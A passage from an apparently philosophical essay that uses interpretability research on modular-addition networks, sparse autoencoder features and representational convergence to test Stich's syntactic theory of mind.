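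The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, without definitions. They may have acquired AlphaZero's concept, or a similar one that was good enough for the puzzles. Their case resembles that of the quiz-show contestant who "knows" that E = mc², and whether they have the same concept depends, as Stich would expect, on what someone needs it for. But the study suggests a response to parochialism that Stich did not consider. If people describe other minds by comparing them with their own, they can describe more by first learning new concepts themselves. A grandmaster who has learned to recognise what AlphaZero represents in a position can find it in other games and give it a name.

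It is still unknown how far people can learn AlphaZero's concepts, partly because of how the researchers chose which ones to teach. They dropped every concept that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn, which made the grandmasters more likely to succeed. The dropped concepts may have been artefacts of the search, or they may have been the ones furthest from human understanding.

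## Can internal structure be compared across models without using content?

Stich wanted psychological laws that hold for many minds. To apply such laws, a psychologist must be able to identify the same type of state in each mind. If researchers can do this for neural networks only by asking what the states represent, laws about internal structure depend on content after all.

### When a network's states count as syntax

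Activations are syntax in the loose sense that Stich and Fodor shared, because they are non-semantic properties that a network's processing depends on. Stich's own theory also requires, in a condition Aydede quotes, that some "interesting" set of causal interactions among the states match the formal relations among abstract objects. Without the word "interesting", the condition would be too easy to meet, because a researcher could choose the activation vectors as the abstract objects and the network's multiplications and additions as the formal relations. Every network would then have a syntax, but networks with different weights would have different syntaxes, and no law would cover two of them.

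A useful formal system has to be simpler than the network and also fit other networks. Researchers come closest to this when they look for circuits, which Millière and Buckner explain are the parts of a network that cause its behaviour on a particular task. A list of the units in a circuit describes only one network. To turn it into syntax in Stich's sense, a researcher must also say in formal terms what each part does, so that different units in another network could fit the same description.

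In 1983 Stich considered three ways to decide whether two people have the same sentence in their heads. The sentences could be compared by causal role, content or physical shape. He dismissed shape and chose causal role for his own theory, but people who compare neural networks use all three.

### Adding on a circle

Small networks trained on modular addition are a standard test case. In this kind of addition, numbers start again from 0 after reaching a fixed limit, much as hours do on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. Researchers often use 59 numbers instead of 12 and represent each number with an arbitrary token. The network learns from examples to take two tokens and output the token for their sum.

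In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network did this. Training had arranged the tokens around a circle, and the network added two numbers by adding their angles. With 12 numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, which gives (0.5, −0.866) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. It then combines these coordinates by the usual rules of trigonometry:

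cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.866, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, where the number 1 is. The network gives higher scores to answers closer to this point and outputs the answer with the highest score.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the Clock algorithm and describe a different one that they found in a similar network. The Clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates, which a language model's architecture can do through attention, a mechanism that combines information from different tokens in proportions it works out for each input. When the researchers fixed these proportions, the network could only add the two points together, and it learned what they call the Pizza algorithm. This starts from the point halfway between the two numbers,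 which lies inside the circle:

½[(0.5, −0.866) + (0, 1)] = (0.25, 0.067)

All pairs of numbers that add up to 1 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network therefore has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to get from units that turn negative sums into zero. One unit passes on x when x is positive, another passes on −x when x is negative, and together they give |x|. In a simple version of the algorithm, the network computes two numbers:

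|0.25| − |0.067| = 0.183

(|0.25 + 0.067| − |0.25 − 0.067|) / √2 = 0.095

The point (0.183, 0.095) is at about 27 degrees, and the nearest number on the clock is again 1.

The Pizza algorithm has a weakness that the Clock algorithm lacks. If the two numbers are opposite each other, like 10 and 4 on a 12-hour clock, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which is on every line. The pair 11 and 5 has the same midpoint, so the network can't tell the two sums apart. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

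### One task, several algorithms

Both of these networks answered every question correctly, so Zhong and colleagues had to look at their structure to tell them apart. In the Pizza network, the score of the correct answer depended heavily on the distance between the two numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means distance makes no difference, the Pizza network was at 0.17 and the Clock network at 0.85. When the researchers isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the researchers allowed attention to vary more.

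Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the networks with one layer, and no more than 12% of those with two to four layers, met the researchers' strict standard for arranging the tokens in circles. Others arranged the tokens along lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition and cites Zhong and colleagues in support, but Zhong and colleagues' figures suggest that the circle is less general.

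Two later papers dispute that Clock and Pizza are really different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Similarly, each unit in the network is active for a group of numbers that are close together on one of the circles, and the network finds the answer by combining several groups that contain it.

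McCracken and colleagues had to renumber units from different circles before comparing them. On one of the circles that Zhong and colleagues found, consecutive numbers are 17 steps apart, so the numbers in order around the circle are 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on. After renumbering, units from Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention looked much the same. The theory also predicts that the number of different circles grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and counts from all three kinds of network fitted this well.

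In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of networks, along with two published by Zhong and colleagues. They looked at all the units belonging to one circle together, just before each unit turns negative sums into zero. Both published networks contained the same disc of midpoints, and two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible but "does not occur naturally in practice". Networks that received the two tokens side by side, rather than added together, learned a doughnut-shaped arrangement, which becomes the disc when flattened.

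These results don't fully contradict the earlier ones, because the two teams relied on different measurements. Two networks can contain the same disc and still differ in how much their final scores depend on distance. Whether they use the same algorithm depends on which differences count, much as the grouping of the three agents in the discussion of Stich's theory depended on the choice of a list of links. In this case, however, each way of grouping the networks supports different predictions:

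| Description | Networks it covers | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the sum modulo 59 | All that learned the task | The answer to each question |
| Combines groups of numbers that contain the answer | Clock, Pizza and simpler networks | How the number of circles grows with the number of tokens |
| Uses midpoints | Pizza networks | Which pairs of numbers get weak scores |
| Lists every weight | One network | Every activation |

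None of these descriptions depends on whether the tokens stand for hours, musical notes or nothing at all. The abstract objects are positions on a circle, the formal relation is the addition of angles, and the network's causal processes match that relation. The descriptions therefore meet Stich's condition for more than one network. Stich could even accept the law about sums, although it resembles Fodor's law about adding machines, because "sum" here only describes which token goes with which pair. But this success may not extend to ordinary beliefs, because the researchers already knew the task's formal structure and could look for it inside the network.

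### Whether features recur

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features in language models without knowing the formal structure in advance. If these features are to serve as syntactic types, repeating the search should at least find the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this under favourable conditions. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, using the same text in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. Each feature has one vector that determines when it is active and another that determines what it adds to the reconstruction. For each kind of vector, an algorithm paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one to maximise their average similarity. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine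 similarity of at least 0.7 in each, meaning the paired vectors were within about 45 degrees of each other.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature had a counterpart in the other autoencoders. They compared only the vectors used for reconstruction, again with a threshold of 0.7.

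| Study and model | Features per autoencoder | Share with a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | about 32,000 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | about 16,000 | about 75% on average |

The figure for GPT-2 is probably higher partly because the test was easier and the autoencoders were smaller. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller autoencoders overlap more. Even when they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features appeared in only one. Some of these had clear descriptions, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but does not give a list of the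 features that the model truly uses.

In GPT-2, most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable ones did most of the work. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were also less random than they seemed, as a small example shows. Suppose two autoencoders each find three features in a three-dimensional space:

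First autoencoder: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

Second autoencoder: (⅔, −⅓, ⅔), (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔)

Either set can describe every point in the space, but the highest cosine similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67. By the usual criterion, the autoencoders have no features in common. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where unstable features from different autoencoders lay largely in the same region of the activation space. A follower of Stich might therefore treat the region, rather than the individual feature, as a syntactic type.

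The threshold also has the flaw that the three agents illustrated. Features A and C can each be 45 degrees from B but at right angles to each other.

Comparing vectors this way amounts to comparing them by shape, the method Stich dismissed. It works only because both autoencoders describe the same model's activations. To match features between models, researchers need other evidence, and the obvious choice is how the features respond to the same inputs.

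### Whether whole representations converge

One can also compare two models without matching individual features, by checking whether they represent the same inputs as similar. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which models' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the models become more capable, even when one models images and another models text.

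One test uses images with captions. For each image, researchers find the k other images whose activations in a vision model are closest to that image's. They do the same for the captions in a language model and count how many neighbours the two lists share. Suppose k is 3. If a beach photograph's nearest neighbours are a harbour, a lake and a desert, and its caption's nearest neighbours are the captions of the harbour, the lake and a ship, the overlap is two thirds. The two models can have different numbers of dimensions because researchers don't compare the models' coordinates directly.

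*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as "overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) are more sceptical. They show that centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once, gives positive scores even to unrelated representations. The scores rise with the number of dimensions, so large models look more alike. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. Two 12-layer models have 144 possible pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

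To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, then recalculated the scores many times to see how high they could get by chance. After the correction, the trend towards convergence on measures like CKA largely disappeared. The overlap between neighbours remained, though the distances to those neighbours differed between models. Chance has little effect on this overlap. With 1,001 images and 10 neighbours for each, two unrelated models would share about 1% of the neighbours.

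Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can hide a real trend when researchers apply it to the best match between layers. For the LLaMA-1 models, it turned a rising trend with size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend for language models kept its direction, so they regard convergence on measures like CKA as an open question. They also reply to Koepke and colleagues, who found that the overlap between neighbours collapsed as the number of images grew. With more images, an image's 10 nearest neighbours are closer to it, which makes the test stricter. In several comparisons, the overlap stayed fairly stable when the number of neighbours compared grew along with the number of images.

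There is also evidence that training makes language models less alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. The similarity that remained after training was concentrated in the early stages of processing and greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. The comparison between trained and untrained models relies on CKA, so it is open to the doubts Gröger and colleagues raised.

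Even if the overlap between neighbours is real, it gives Stich only part of what he needs. It shows that two models group inputs in similar ways, but not that their states have similar effects. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Two models can have the same inputs as neighbours but at different distances, so a theorist still has to decide which kind of similarity makes two states the same.

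### What the matching takes for granted

Researchers can match the vectors of two autoencoders without using content, but only within one model. To compare different models, they usually need a list of shared inputs. If both models read English, researchers can make this list without knowing what the text means, because they can identify each sentence by its spelling. If the inputs are images and captions, somebody has to know which caption describes which picture, and the test depends on getting these pairs right. The same problem would arise in comparing a model trained only on English with one trained only on Japanese, because the researchers would need translations.

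The choice of inputs matters even when the pairing does not involve meaning. People select the text and images, usually ones that interest people. Two models could agree on all of these and differ on inputs that nobody thought to include. Aydede argued that a syntactic psychologist has to rely on content to get started, and researchers comparing models rely on it to choose their inputs. The results can still be about structure, because anyone can repeat the measurements without knowing what the sentences mean.

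*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that these comparisons use too little content. It argues that without an account of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another, similar activations may reflect chance correlations instead of a shared representation of reality. This is a good objection to the claim that models converge on reality, but Stich could ignore it because he would not describe the states as representing anything.

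Comparing features by their labels relies on content most directly. Someone who matches a percentage-sign feature in one model to a percentage-sign feature in another assumes that both labels are accurate and that features with the same label have the same causes and effects. Labels do carry some information about structure. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the descriptions of features, it distinguished stable features from unstable ones with an accuracy of 0.88. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. But this result comes from a single model, and it does not show that two features with the same label have the same function.

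The work on modular addition avoids these problems by comparing causal roles, as Stich recommended. This comparison is demanding, since researchers needed a formula for what the units compute and still disagree about how many different algorithms the models use.

### What each description predicts

Anyone with all of a network's weights can predict every output by running the network. It is more useful to compare descriptions short enough for a person to reason with.

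Zhong and colleagues report results that only a structural description predicts. They removed all but one of the circles from the Pizza network's representations of its tokens. If the network works with midpoints, it should then fail on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on the remaining circle. Its accuracy was 91.4% with three circles, but with one it fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for pairs at certain distances. The Clock network answered every question correctly with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on distance when the researchers isolated single circles. Knowing only that both networks "believe" that 10 plus 3 is 13 would give no reason to expect either network's results, or any difference between them.

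Knowing what a model believes can also help predict its answers when its internal structure is unknown. Someone who knew only that one of Slocum and colleagues' models believed the implanted false claim about cakes could have predicted many of its answers about ovens and bakeries, but nobody had a description of the model's circuits that would have allowed the same predictions. Modular addition is a simpler case, though it hardly counts as belief. Many networks that learned the task perfectly had no circles and used algorithms that Zhong and colleagues left for later study, yet anyone who knew that these networks could do modular addition could predict their answers to new questions.

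Predictions based on a model's beliefs can also be wrong. If someone had used sentence completions to infer what Tian and Rizoiu's models believed about capital cities, they would have predicted the wrong city in most of the games.
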